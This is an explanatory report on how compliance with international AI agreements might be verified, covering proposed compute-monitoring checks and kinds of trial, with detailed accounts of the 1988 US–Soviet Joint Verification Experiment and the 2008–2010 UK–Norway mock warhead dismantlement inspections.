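# Trial inspections and joint experiments for verifying AI agreements

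## What a verification trial is, and what an AI agreement would need checked

Verification is the process of confirming that actors comply with agreed rules (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*), so that the parties to an agreement don't have to take each other's word. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, do this when they measure the uranium at a power station and compare the result with what the state reported. Researchers have proposed agreements that would do something similar for advanced AI, mostly by monitoring or limiting the very large computing projects behind the most capable models. A trial is any exercise that tests a verification method before an agreement depends on it, such as sending a practice team of inspectors through a data center.

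A government that limits its own AI work gives up an advantage immediately. In return it gets the other side's restraint, which it can see only through the checks. Without trials, it would have to make that trade relying on engineers' estimates of how well the checks work.

Nuclear negotiators faced a version of this problem in 1963. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the resulting treaty did not ban underground testing. In 1988, the two countries measured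 nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out their methods.

No agreement on AI yet gives one state's inspectors the right to visit another's sites, but the United States and China have begun talks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a new dialogue for sharing testing methods, with a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

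### What a host would want to hide

The host is the party being inspected, and the inspector is the party that checks. If Chinese officials inspected a data center in Texas, the United States would be the host. Technical papers call the host the prover and the inspector the verifier.

An AI data center is an industrial building full of specialized chips, with the networking, power and cooling to run them together. Most of the secrets are in what the chips are doing. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are more or less the finished product, because someone who copies them can run the model. The training code contains the developer's methods. The data includes both what the model learned from and what its users typed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, treats the weights, code and data as far more sensitive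 than the location of the chips, because a rival could use them immediately.

Location still matters somewhat. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* raises the prospect that adversaries will pay more attention to data centers as a way of imposing costs on rivals, which gives a host a reason to guard its floor plans. States have swallowed worse, however. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, as Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out. (This is Mauricio Baker, also the lead author of the RAND paper.)

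The usual compromise is managed access, a set of negotiated rules that let inspectors check a claim on site while the host protects its secrets. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, the host opened the front end of a missile but put a soft cover over the contents, so that inspectors could count the warhead-carrying vehicles without learning their design. An information barrier is a machine that measures something secret and shows inspectors only an agreed result, such as a green light if an object gives off the radiation expected of a warhead. For AI, Baker and colleagues imagine a computing cluster whose security both sides have confirmed. The host could load its weights and data onto the cluster, which would output little more than "pass" or "fail".

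Daley doubts that this bargain ever becomes stable. Adding assurance can expose something valuable, limiting that exposure leaves some doubt, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more assurance.

### The four checks

Baker and colleagues confine themselves to large-scale computing, by which they mean what thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months. In their scheme, AI companies and cloud providers first declare, in confidence, which large clusters they own and what they use them for. Declared compute is whatever appears in those reports, such as a registered cluster outside Shanghai. Undeclared compute is whatever the reports leave out, such as a second cluster in a warehouse nearby. That leaves four claims to check:

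- 1A: The host has reported its declared uses accurately. A cheat might report a weather simulation and train a language model instead.
- 1B: The declared uses have the properties that the rules require. A host might honestly declare a model that lacks a required approval, or training data with prohibited biological sequences in it, and hope that nobody notices.
- 2A: Declared clusters have no hidden uses. Here the cheat leaves a large job off the list.
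- 2B: No undeclared clusters exist that are large enough to matter, whether in one secret building or scattered over many.

Most technical proposals serve only some of these. Recomputation means re-running a sample of declared work on trusted machines to see whether the results match. It bears mainly on 1A. For example, inspectors might repeat a short stretch of a declared training run and compare the weights. Attestation is a chip's cryptographically signed statement about its identity or the software it runs. A chip could confirm that it started up with approved software, which would help with 1A and 2A. Power meters could also help with 2A by showing whether a cluster drew more electricity than its declared jobs would need. Other researchers also use these labels. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between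 a data center's clusters and the outside world, and places that method under 1A and 2A.

This equipment is useful for 2B only after someone has found the building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the seabed as one place where a state might put its "dark compute". Once a site is under suspicion, another party could demand a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice. *Article X* of the draft AI treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let any party ask a new international agency for such an inspection.

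If all four claims are true, the host has not broken the rules through large-scale use of AI chips. If one claim is badly checked, checking the others well hardly helps. As an invented example, suppose inspectors would catch a violation with probability 0.9 under 1A, 0.9 under 1B, 0.8 under 2A and 0.3 under 2B. A host that knows this would violate 2B by building a secret cluster, and the whole system would catch it with probability 0.3, even if 1A were improved to 0.99. So a trial of one check can go very well without making the system as a whole more effective.

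Baker and colleagues qualify this rule of thumb. A secret cluster may cost so much that a host prefers the riskier false report. A host might also split a violation, doing a little unreported work in a declared cluster and a little more in a hidden one, so they suggest stricter thresholds for each check.

Nuclear verification was weakest at the counterpart of 2B. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under IAEA agreements, and inspections missed them while concentrating on declared facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the same weakness in AI. They compared eight proposals and found that these paid more attention to chips already under monitoring than to hidden ones. They argue that 2B fails first as the computing needed for a violation shrinks, because small facilities are hard to tell from ordinary buildings and there are many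 more buildings to search.

### Methods that exist mostly on paper

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list ten methods and sort them by how much cooperation each needs. Five are national technical means, which a state can use to monitor another state without its permission. The term normally suggests satellites photographing a missile base, but the paper extends it to whistleblowers and the tracking of energy use, customs records and financial transactions. Three more are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The last two depend on chip design: chips that reveal their location, and chips that automatically report unauthorized use.

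Wasil and colleagues also describe how a state might get around the methods. It could put a data center inside a power plant to mask the electricity it draws, or bury it and pump the heat into a large body of water. Satellite analysts could overlook the buried site, which would be a missed violation, or flag an innocent warehouse with large cooling units, which would be a false alarm. Wasil and colleagues reasoned about these countermoves without testing them, and they ask for future exercises in which people try to beat a whole verification system.

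*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. It starts from three things a government might want to know: where the chips are, whether known chips are doing a large training run, and whether a safety test was done on the right model. Its most useful point for anyone planning a trial is that access can often replace technology. Inspectors could begin counting chips and mounting cameras immediately if hosts let them in. Verifying a chip's location remotely is harder, because each chip signs its messages with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can fake the location.

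Another of Scher and Thiergart's ideas is for inspectors to cap the data that can flow in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips, which they could do without seeing the host's code. The group could still answer users' questions, which takes little traffic, but it could not efficiently join other groups in a training run, which takes much more. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, but they consider the vast majority of the approaches in their survey to be years of research away from use.

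Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, sound more hopeful. They think that with serious effort, states could verify rules on data centers within a few years, for example by installing purpose-built monitoring hardware and constructing one data center that both sides have verified. They see severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons, and such obstacles would also make it harder to verify the US–Chinese understanding on military decisions.

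The estimates "years of research" and "within a few years" may well mean the same length of time. The larger difficulty is the evidence behind them. Wasil and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Baker and colleagues all worked from the literature, their own analysis and conversations with experts (18 formal interviews in the RAND paper). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, though labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. That is probably right about the technology, but it would take a trial to find out whether a visiting team could tell a compliant hall of chips from a non-compliant one under the host's managed-access rules. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their chip-based and device-based methods also need testing. They expect these methods to be open to circumvention until there is substantial progress,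 and they recommend pilot programs and red teams to achieve it.

### Kinds of trial

Trials differ in how much of them is real. The equipment and the site can be real or stand-ins, the adversary can be an actual rival or a colleague playing one, and a government may or may not have something to lose from the result.

| Kind of trial | Equipment | Site | Adversary | Political stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
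| Engineering test | Real, often a prototype | Laboratory | None | None |
| Red team | Real | Usually a laboratory | Hired attackers | Low |
| Mock inspection | Real or partly real | Real or staged | Role players | Low, since the agreement is imaginary |
| Tabletop exercise | None | None | Role players | Low |
| Joint experiment by rival states | Real | Real | A real rival, on its best behavior | Real |

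An engineering test can cover a single step in the verification process. Similarly, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) rehearses parts of an inspection separately. CTBTO's *On-Site Inspection Exercises* lists a 2023 exercise in Austria on environmental sampling and the field laboratory, and a separate one that year on logistics. A red team is a group assigned to defeat a verification system to expose its weaknesses, such as engineers paid to make a chip give a false location.

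In a mock inspection, one team plays the host and another plays the inspectors. British and Norwegian specialists did this to rehearse visits to a warhead dismantlement site. The *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes another mock inspection, held at a real site in Switzerland. The participants imagined a treaty that required states to remove nuclear weapons from storage sites at certain military bases, and they used radiation measurements to confirm that the objects they inspected were not nuclear.

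A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which players take roles and work through a scenario. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a three-day workshop at which the center had 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers simulate a negotiation. Such an exercise can expose a rule that two governments would read differently. The workshop used no instruments, so it could not show whether they would fail.

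The 1988 experiment belongs in the bottom row of the table. Even in that experiment the rival was cooperating, so no row describes a trial against an opponent who is really trying to cheat on a treaty.

### Baker's case for starting early

Baker (2023) argues that states should have an initial, incomplete verification system for AI before they need a strong one. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA inspections at first covered only research reactors. They expanded during the 1960s to all of a state's declared nuclear facilities and in the 1990s, in many states, to undeclared ones. Washington and Moscow relied on satellites and other remote means to verify their first arms treaties, then accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles, and later of long-range missiles.

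According to Baker, early, limited systems make later demands less shocking. Governments learn while the stakes are low that they can tolerate inspectors, and lawyers gain a precedent. In the IAEA's early years, states would have rejected short-notice inspections as a violation of sovereignty, but these inspections later became an important part of the system. Legal design also matters, because the agency could bring new technology into inspections by majority vote, while widening their scope required each state to ratify the change, which took years longer and still has not happened everywhere.

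The history is consistent with the argument but does not prove it. There are only a few nuclear systems to learn from, and the biggest expansion followed a scandal. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons program in buildings next to the ones they had been visiting. Perhaps the shock caused the expansion, and the existing system merely happened to be there. Baker would answer that the shock produced results fastest where authority already existed, and the IAEA did find that it already had powers it had not used, such as environmental sampling. The episode also shows the danger of an incomplete system, since inspections of declared sites gave false comfort about Iraq for years. Baker therefore wants flexible authority from the start, so that states can close gaps quickly. Nuclear inspectors took three decades to get from research reactors to secret sites,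 and states may not have that long with AI.

A trial is more limited than the system Baker has in mind because it ends and leaves no standing authority behind, but it can still supply some of the precedent. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes something in between. The United States would check where its exported chips are through site visits, video inspections and the time a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. These checks would help enforce existing export rules and test methods for later agreements. But a rival power negotiating as an equal could refuse inspectors much more easily than a buyer who needs American chips.

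## The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment

In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a nuclear device underground while scientists from the other country measured it with their own instruments. The two governments had agreed in 1974 to limit the size of such explosions, and they wanted to settle how to check the limit. The experiment is the closest precedent for a joint US–Chinese trial of AI verification. Some of its critics thought its real purpose was to use up time.

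### The dispute over 150 kilotons

President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons (equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT), roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the head of the US arms control agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the secretary of defense insisted on 150, which interfered least with American weapons design. Verification had little to do with the choice, since seismologists could have monitored any of the three limits from outside the testing country.

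The treaty went unratified for sixteen years, though both sides said they were observing it. Ratification would have triggered an exchange of data about the test sites, including the yields of some past explosions. Until that exchange took place, the United States had to estimate the size of Soviet tests without a trustworthy figure for any of them.

The US Air Force's monitoring center soon began to report Soviet tests well over the limit. The Carter administration protested in private, and Soviet officials rejected the claims. In the 1980s the Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Soviet officials questioned whether the Americans were complying.

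### From ground motion to kilotons

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, as an earthquake does. The fastest are P waves, which stations thousands of kilometers away can record. Seismologists turn the recording into a yield in two steps. They first calculate a magnitude:

m = log(A/T) + C

Here A is the size of the largest wave in the first few seconds, T is the length of one cycle, and C corrects for the distance to the station. They average the magnitudes from many stations, then solve a second equation for the yield, Y:

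m = a + b log Y + site correction

The constants a and b come from explosions of known yield. For the United States, these were its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

The site correction caused most of the trouble. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is cold and transmits it well. The same bomb therefore looks bigger in Kazakhstan. American scientists had seen the problem in 1965, when they exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

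In 1977 a scientific panel advising the monitoring center accepted that estimates of Soviet yields needed a correction, but it recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, half a correction leaves a large error. The government keeps the real constants secret, but if b is 0.8 and the right correction is 0.35 magnitude units, applying half of it overestimates every yield by a factor of 10^(0.175/0.8), or about 1.65. A legal 150-kiloton test would then look like one of almost 250 kilotons, causing a false alarm.

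The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical matters, reviewed the evidence in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). Depending on the correction used, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 seemed to exceed the 150-kiloton limit. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit. Roughly half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will produce an estimate above 150, so a country that complies but tests near the limit should expect a few high estimates. Marsh and Evernden (1987) argued in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that claims of Soviet cheating were incorrect and resulted from a failure to account for geology.

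*Nuclear Testing* is the transcript of a 1988 debate between Thomas Cochran, a scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, and Robert Barker, a Defense Department official who had led the American negotiators. Cochran asked how the administration could allege a violation using a technique it had no confidence in. Barker replied that they had only had seismology, and that the accusation also rested on other evidence, which he did not describe.

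### The size of the error

American officials described their seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. This means that 95% of estimates of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and over half would fall between 118 and 190 kilotons.

Seismologists can narrow the range by measuring several kinds of wave. Rayleigh waves travel along the Earth's surface, for example, while Lg waves stay trapped in the upper crust. Suppose that there are Z methods, each with an uncertainty factor of K, and that their random errors are independent. On a logarithmic scale, the 95% range of one method extends a distance of ln K on each side of the true value. Averaging Z independent estimates divides that distance by √Z, so the combined factor, F, is:

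F = exp(ln K / √Z)

With K = 2, the results are:

| Number of methods | Combined factor | 95% range for a 150-kiloton explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 75–300 kilotons |
| 2 | about 1.6 | 92–245 kilotons |
| 3 | about 1.5 | 101–224 kilotons |

At the Nevada site, estimates from P waves alone had an uncertainty factor of 1.45, compared with 1.74 for Lg waves and 2.13 for a measure based on surface waves. The Pentagon's research agency combined the three in a weighted average with a factor of 1.33, as expected if their errors were independent.

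Averaging reduces only random errors, so if every method shares a mistaken assumption about the test site, the average will contain the same mistake. Scientists can correct this by calibration. They explode a device at the site, measure its yield independently, and see what magnitude the distant stations record. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that combined seismic methods could already measure large Soviet tests to within a factor of 1.5 or 1.6, and that calibration would reduce this to 1.3.

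### Why the error does not make cheating safe

In 1987 Barker told the Senate that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons could have been as large as 300. The Soviet Union could not have relied on this uncertainty to hide 300-kiloton tests, because nobody can choose the direction of a random error. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, a 300-kiloton explosion has about 1 chance in 40 of producing an estimate of 150 or less, and the same chance of producing one above 600. The chance that two such explosions would both appear legal is about 1 in 1,600, and for three it is about 1 in 64,000.

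Smaller violations are harder to catch. A 200-kiloton test has about a 1 in 8 chance of producing an estimate above 300, compared with at most 1 in 40 for a legal test. A state that ran one such test would probably escape a confident accusation. If it ran ten, the chance of at least one estimate above 300 would be about 74%, compared with 22% for ten legal tests at exactly 150 kilotons. A program of illegal tests is therefore much more likely to be detected than a single one. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty for similar reasons. They thought that sustained cheating would show up and that an occasional large test would bring little military advantage.

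A systematic error is more useful to a cheat than a random one. If the American formula made every Soviet test look 25% smaller than it was, and Soviet scientists knew this, they could test at 200 kilotons and appear to be testing at 150. Removing this kind of error is a better reason to calibrate a test site than gaining precision.

### A cable beside the bomb

The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet tests on site, with a technique called CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments). It works as follows:

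1. Workers drill a second hole parallel to the one that holds the bomb, about ten meters away, and lower an electrical cable past the depth of the bomb.
2. The bomb explodes, and its shock wave spreads through the rock. The wave crushes the cable and short-circuits it where it hits.
3. A recorder on the surface sends pulses down the cable. The time each pulse takes to return shows how much cable is left, and therefore how far the shock wave has spread.
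4. Analysts fit these distances to a formula based on earlier American tests. A larger bomb produces a faster shock wave.

One version of the formula is R = 6.29 W^(1/3) (t/W^(1/3))^0.475, where R is the radius of the shock wave in meters, W is the yield in kilotons and t is the time in milliseconds. After one millisecond, the radius is 15.1 meters for a 150-kiloton bomb and 17.1 meters for a 300-kiloton bomb. Doubling the yield adds only about two meters to the radius, so a one-meter error in the surveyed distance between the cable and the bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

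The administration claimed CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons, in types of rock that American testers already knew. Van der Vink and Paine complain that officials often left out the condition about rock. They also object to calling CORRTEX a "direct" measurement, because, like seismology, it infers the yield from the movement of the ground. The Office of Technology Assessment thought well-calibrated seismology could do about as well.

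Accuracy to within a factor of two had been good enough in 1974, but by the late 1980s officials treated a factor of 1.3 as the acceptable level. Many people suspected that they had chosen that number because CORRTEX could reach it.

CORRTEX also required much more access. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that foreign personnel would spend about ten weeks at the site before each test. They would have to inspect the outside of the container holding the bomb, since an unusual shape could distort the reading. Their cables could also pick up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, from which an expert could learn about the bomb's design. To prevent this, the Americans built recorders that did not capture the sensitive part of the signal, and they could insist that Soviet equipment do the same. The recorders served much the same purpose as an information barrier.

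### Two explosions

Soviet negotiators preferred seismology and had resisted CORRTEX, partly because they feared the Americans would use it to spy. They gave way in December 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reports that each side would measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's test site, and could use either method. Teams visited each other's sites in January 1988, and the foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement in Moscow in May. In June the two governments exchanged the test-site data they had promised in the 1974 treaty.

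The first explosion, code-named Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August. Several dozen Soviet scientists attended, led by Viktor Mikhailov. According to a White House statement from that day (Reagan Library, 1988), the United States hoped to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine American use of CORRTEX. The administration had already chosen its method, and the experiment was partly meant to persuade the Soviet Union to accept it.

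The result embarrassed the Americans. Van der Vink and Paine cite a *Washington Post* report that CORRTEX, with cables in both the bomb's hole and the second hole, measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismologists, using the distant measurements that the Americans had called unreliable, got 140 kilotons, which was the planned yield. Its headline was "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'". American officials insisted that the explosion had been below the limit.

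If the true yield was 140 kilotons, a reading of 163 was about 16% too high. That is well within the 30% that the administration had claimed for CORRTEX, as Van der Vink and Paine concede in a footnote, so the reading was consistent with the claim. But one explosion could not confirm it, because a much worse method, accurate only to within a factor of two, would still come within 30% of the true yield about 54% of the time. Telling the two apart would take many explosions. Before the experiment, the administration's figure for the two-hole arrangement was based on four tests in Nevada.

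The roles reversed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, when American scientists measured a Soviet explosion. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) estimated its yield at 113 kilotons by combining surface-wave and body-wave measurements, using calibration curves that predated the test. Barker said the United States now had one Soviet data point it could trust, and would need many more to know how accurate seismology was.

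On the day of the Semipalatinsk explosion, before anyone could have analyzed its result properly, the White House said in a second statement (Reagan Library, 1988) that the experiments had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX. The claim of nonintrusiveness is somewhat easier to accept, since both governments had let foreign teams work beside their bombs and neither called off the experiment. Still, tolerating visitors once, with months of preparation, is different from hosting them for every large test.

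Outsiders could not check much of this. According to van der Vink and Paine, the American government refused to publish the official yield of the Soviet explosion, or the yields Moscow had supplied for five earlier tests, although Soviet officials had given permission. The chief American negotiator said that the two sides had never agreed to release the data. NRDC and a lawyers' group sued for the data, and the court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union dissolved.

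Participants tend to remember the contact between the two teams. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Mikhailov as saying that the main result was the chance for personal contact with American nuclear physicists. Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet weapons scientist, considered the trust between the teams the most important outcome and traced later cooperation between the two countries' laboratories to it. These recollections come from people who enjoyed the work, and trust among scientists does not bind their governments. But the trust was a benefit that two separate national tests of the same equipment would not have produced.

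### The private seismic project

Private American scientists had reached the Soviet test site two years before the government did. In May 1986, during a Soviet pause in testing, NRDC signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site. The first equipment went in around Semipalatinsk that July. Cochran's *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban* (1988) describes this as the first time the Soviet Union had admitted American scientists for arms control verification. By late 1988 the project had four stations at new locations in the Soviet Union.

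The partners also used chemical explosions of known size to calibrate how the ground carried seismic waves. Soviet crews set them off near their test site, and a station 255 kilometers away clearly recorded a 10-ton explosion even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand were arriving at the same time. On the American side, the experimenters detonated 10 tons of TNT under the Black Rock Desert in Nevada on 29 April 1988, according to the Black Rock Desert Wiki's *1988 Nuclear Verification Experiment*. That was 1/15,000 of the treaty limit.

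Such explosions could show how well seismic waves travel through a region, but they could not settle how a nuclear bomb transfers its energy to the surrounding rock. Experts disagreed about how far they could extrapolate from a few stations to a network covering the whole Soviet Union. But the project needed no access to a bomb, so it put no weapon secrets at risk. It also produced evidence about detecting small explosions at a distance, which inspectors would have to do under a complete test ban. CORRTEX can't help with that, because it needs a cable in a hole beside the explosion, and a country testing in secret would not drill one for inspectors.

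The private work soon led to a larger program. In April 1988 IRIS, a consortium of American universities, and the US Geological Survey began a joint program with the Soviet Academy, with plans for about 20 stations. The private group had found out that Soviet officials would agree before the US government had to risk a refusal.

### Ratification and the charge of delay

After the Semipalatinsk explosion, the official negotiators returned to Geneva and eventually completed detailed verification protocols for the 1974 treaty and for a companion 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those used for excavation. On 25 September 1990 the Senate unanimously consented to ratify both. The James Martin Center credits the experiment with making this possible. The sequence of events is consistent with that view, since Soviet negotiators accepted on-site measurement, which removed the administration's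 stated objection to the treaties.

By then the measurements were of little use, because the Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, a month after the Senate's vote. Cochran had expected the experiment to lead to early ratification and then to talks on lowering the 150-kiloton limit. Instead, ratification took two years, and the Bush administration said it would not consider any new restriction until after a further period of implementation, whose length it did not state.

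Van der Vink and Paine believe that the administration wanted to delay a complete test ban. Verifying one would have required seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, but the administration put its effort into a technique that was useless for that purpose. In 1987 the White House rejected a proposal from members of Congress for 12 government seismic stations on Soviet territory, while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from there. Van der Vink and Paine quote a former Pentagon official, who wrote in 1988 that time spent on discussions and experiments with irrelevant monitoring techniques made it easier to resist demands for a complete ban. Unnamed White House officials told *Scientific American* something similar.

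Van der Vink and Paine both had a stake in the dispute. Van der Vink worked for IRIS, which was installing the seismic stations, and had directed the Office of Technology Assessment study that the administration attacked. Paine worked for NRDC, which ran the private project and campaigned against nuclear testing. Readers don't have to trust them to accept their technical criticisms, since anyone can check the arithmetic of a factor of two. Their account of the administration's motives deserves more caution, although the Pentagon official's remark is hard to explain away.

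Even if some officials wanted delay, the experiment may not have caused much. The Reagan administration said openly that it would keep testing for as long as the United States relied on nuclear deterrence. A treaty banning all tests would have needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate, which had already voted down a one-kiloton limit. The Soviet government also went along with the experiment willingly, perhaps to avoid offending Washington during more important arms talks, as one Soviet official told Paine.

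A clearer case of displacement came before the experiment, when work on verifying the old limit took the place of a push for a much lower one. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to cut off money for tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint and accepted American monitoring. The provision was dropped that autumn, when President Reagan agreed to send the two old treaties to the Senate instead.

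The September 1987 agreement that started the official talks named further limits on testing as the next step after ratification. But it set no date for them and tied them to progress on disarmament in general, so the administration could hold a successful trial and still postpone the limits. Congress lost patience in September 1992 and imposed a moratorium on American tests by law.

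## Mock inspections in nuclear and chemical arms control

In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions that both governments had announced. Checking that a state has dismantled a nuclear warhead is harder, because inspectors have to track the warhead through a secret facility without looking closely at either. Governments have rehearsed such inspections since 1967, mostly at home or with close allies. Some of the best-documented rehearsals took place between 2008 and 2010, when Britain and Norway took turns inspecting a mock nuclear weapon.

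### Why Norway took part

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five states as nuclear powers and forbids them to help other countries build nuclear weapons. It also obliges all its members to pursue disarmament. A country without nuclear weapons, such as Norway, therefore has good reason to ask whether a nuclear power has destroyed a warhead, but its inspectors must not learn how the warhead works.

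At a treaty conference in 2005, Britain offered to study this problem with other governments. In 2007, researchers from four Norwegian laboratories began working with Britain's Ministry of Defence and the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes British warheads. According to the two governments' report, *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2010), a nuclear and a non-nuclear state had never tried to collaborate in this field before. The participants thought other countries would trust a verification system more readily if non-nuclear states had helped develop it.

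The partners swapped roles for the first two exercises. Norway played Torland, a nuclear power that had promised to dismantle its ten remaining "Odin" bombs. Britain played Luvania, a non-nuclear state that would inspect the dismantlement of one of them. The swap let each side see the problem from the other's position and reduced the risk of a leak, since the Norwegian hosts had no real bomb secrets to reveal. A Norwegian nuclear site served as Torland's weapons laboratory, and the mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt-60 in place of plutonium.

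Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2010) give the most detailed account in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. They worked for VERTIC, a London nonprofit that was the project's independent observer. VERTIC was somewhat less independent than that role suggests, because it also advised the project and helped explain it to the public (UK–Norway Initiative, *Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification*, 2009). Even so, they write frankly about what went wrong.

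### Negotiating the rules

In December 2008, a month after a dry run, the British inspectors toured the site and negotiated what they could do on their next visit. The Norwegian hosts agreed to many requests only "in principle", which left them able to refuse later. This can be a legitimate precaution, because answers that are harmless individually can together reveal a secret, so a host may want to see all the requests before granting any.

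In one argument, the inspectors asked to measure the bomb outside its container because they could not otherwise be sure they were measuring the bomb. The hosts suspected a ploy and refused, and the inspectors admitted that they had partly wanted more time to look at the bomb's shape. An honest inspector could make the same request as a spy, so the host learns little from it.

The two teams drafted a monitoring agreement, but it left out so much that the planners had to hold another meeting outside the game. They gave the players the results as minutes, which many of the British players did not read.

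### From the gate to the final report

The inspectors returned in June 2009 to follow the Odin from its arrival to the storage of its "pit", the core of nuclear material. The visit went as follows:

1. **Entry.** The hosts asked for the inspectors' résumés in advance, to run imaginary background checks. Whenever the inspectors entered the high-security area, the hosts checked their identities, took their phones and watches, and searched them with a metal detector. Inspectors wrote only on numbered notepads, and the hosts read the notes before releasing them.
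2. **Clearing the rooms.** The inspectors swept the dismantlement area with radiation detectors, in case someone had hidden material there to swap for the real thing. Then they applied seals. Each seal carried a dab of adhesive with glitter in it, which forms a random pattern that is hard to copy. The inspectors photographed the patterns and later flicked between old and new photographs to look for changes.
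3. **The information barrier.** The bomb arrived in a closed container. A detector measured the gamma rays coming out, and software checked whether they matched the declared material. A green light meant that they did. A red light meant that the material was absent or that there was too little of it. The device then deleted the data.
4. **Dismantlement.** The hosts took the bomb apart out of sight. Outside, the inspectors scanned every person and object that crossed the perimeter, except for sealed containers that the hosts said held the bomb or its parts.
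5. **Checking the parts.** After each stage, the inspectors used the information barrier on the container that supposedly held the pit. They checked all the other containers with ordinary radiation detectors, to confirm that these held nothing radioactive. At the end they swept the rooms again, and the hosts moved the pit to a monitored store.
6. **The report.** The inspectors wrote up their findings, and the hosts commented on them.

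Managed access often broke down in practice. Under the agreement, the hosts were to take all measurements while the inspectors watched, but after a misunderstanding the inspectors took them all. The inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts and could measure containers unsupervised. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly. An employee who had not heard about the exercise pulled on a door and disturbed its seals, which could easily have looked like tampering. The players had imagined a security camera there as part of the exercise, and they used its imaginary footage to clear him.

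In their final report, the inspectors said they had high confidence that the objects the hosts called the Odin and its containers had gone through the declared process. The information barrier had shown a green light all four times. The hosts were satisfied that they had protected Torland's secrets, though this was a generous judgment because they had lost control of the measurements.

### What the green light meant

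The inspectors could not confirm that the object had ever been an Odin bomb. Participants called this the initialization problem. In a real inspection, a cheating host could put some plutonium in a fake bomb, dismantle the fake in front of the inspectors and keep the real one. The British–Norwegian device would still give a green light, because it only checked that the right kind of material was present. An earlier information barrier, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed between 1996 and 2002, also checked the material's isotopic composition and minimum mass, but a good enough fake could pass those tests too.

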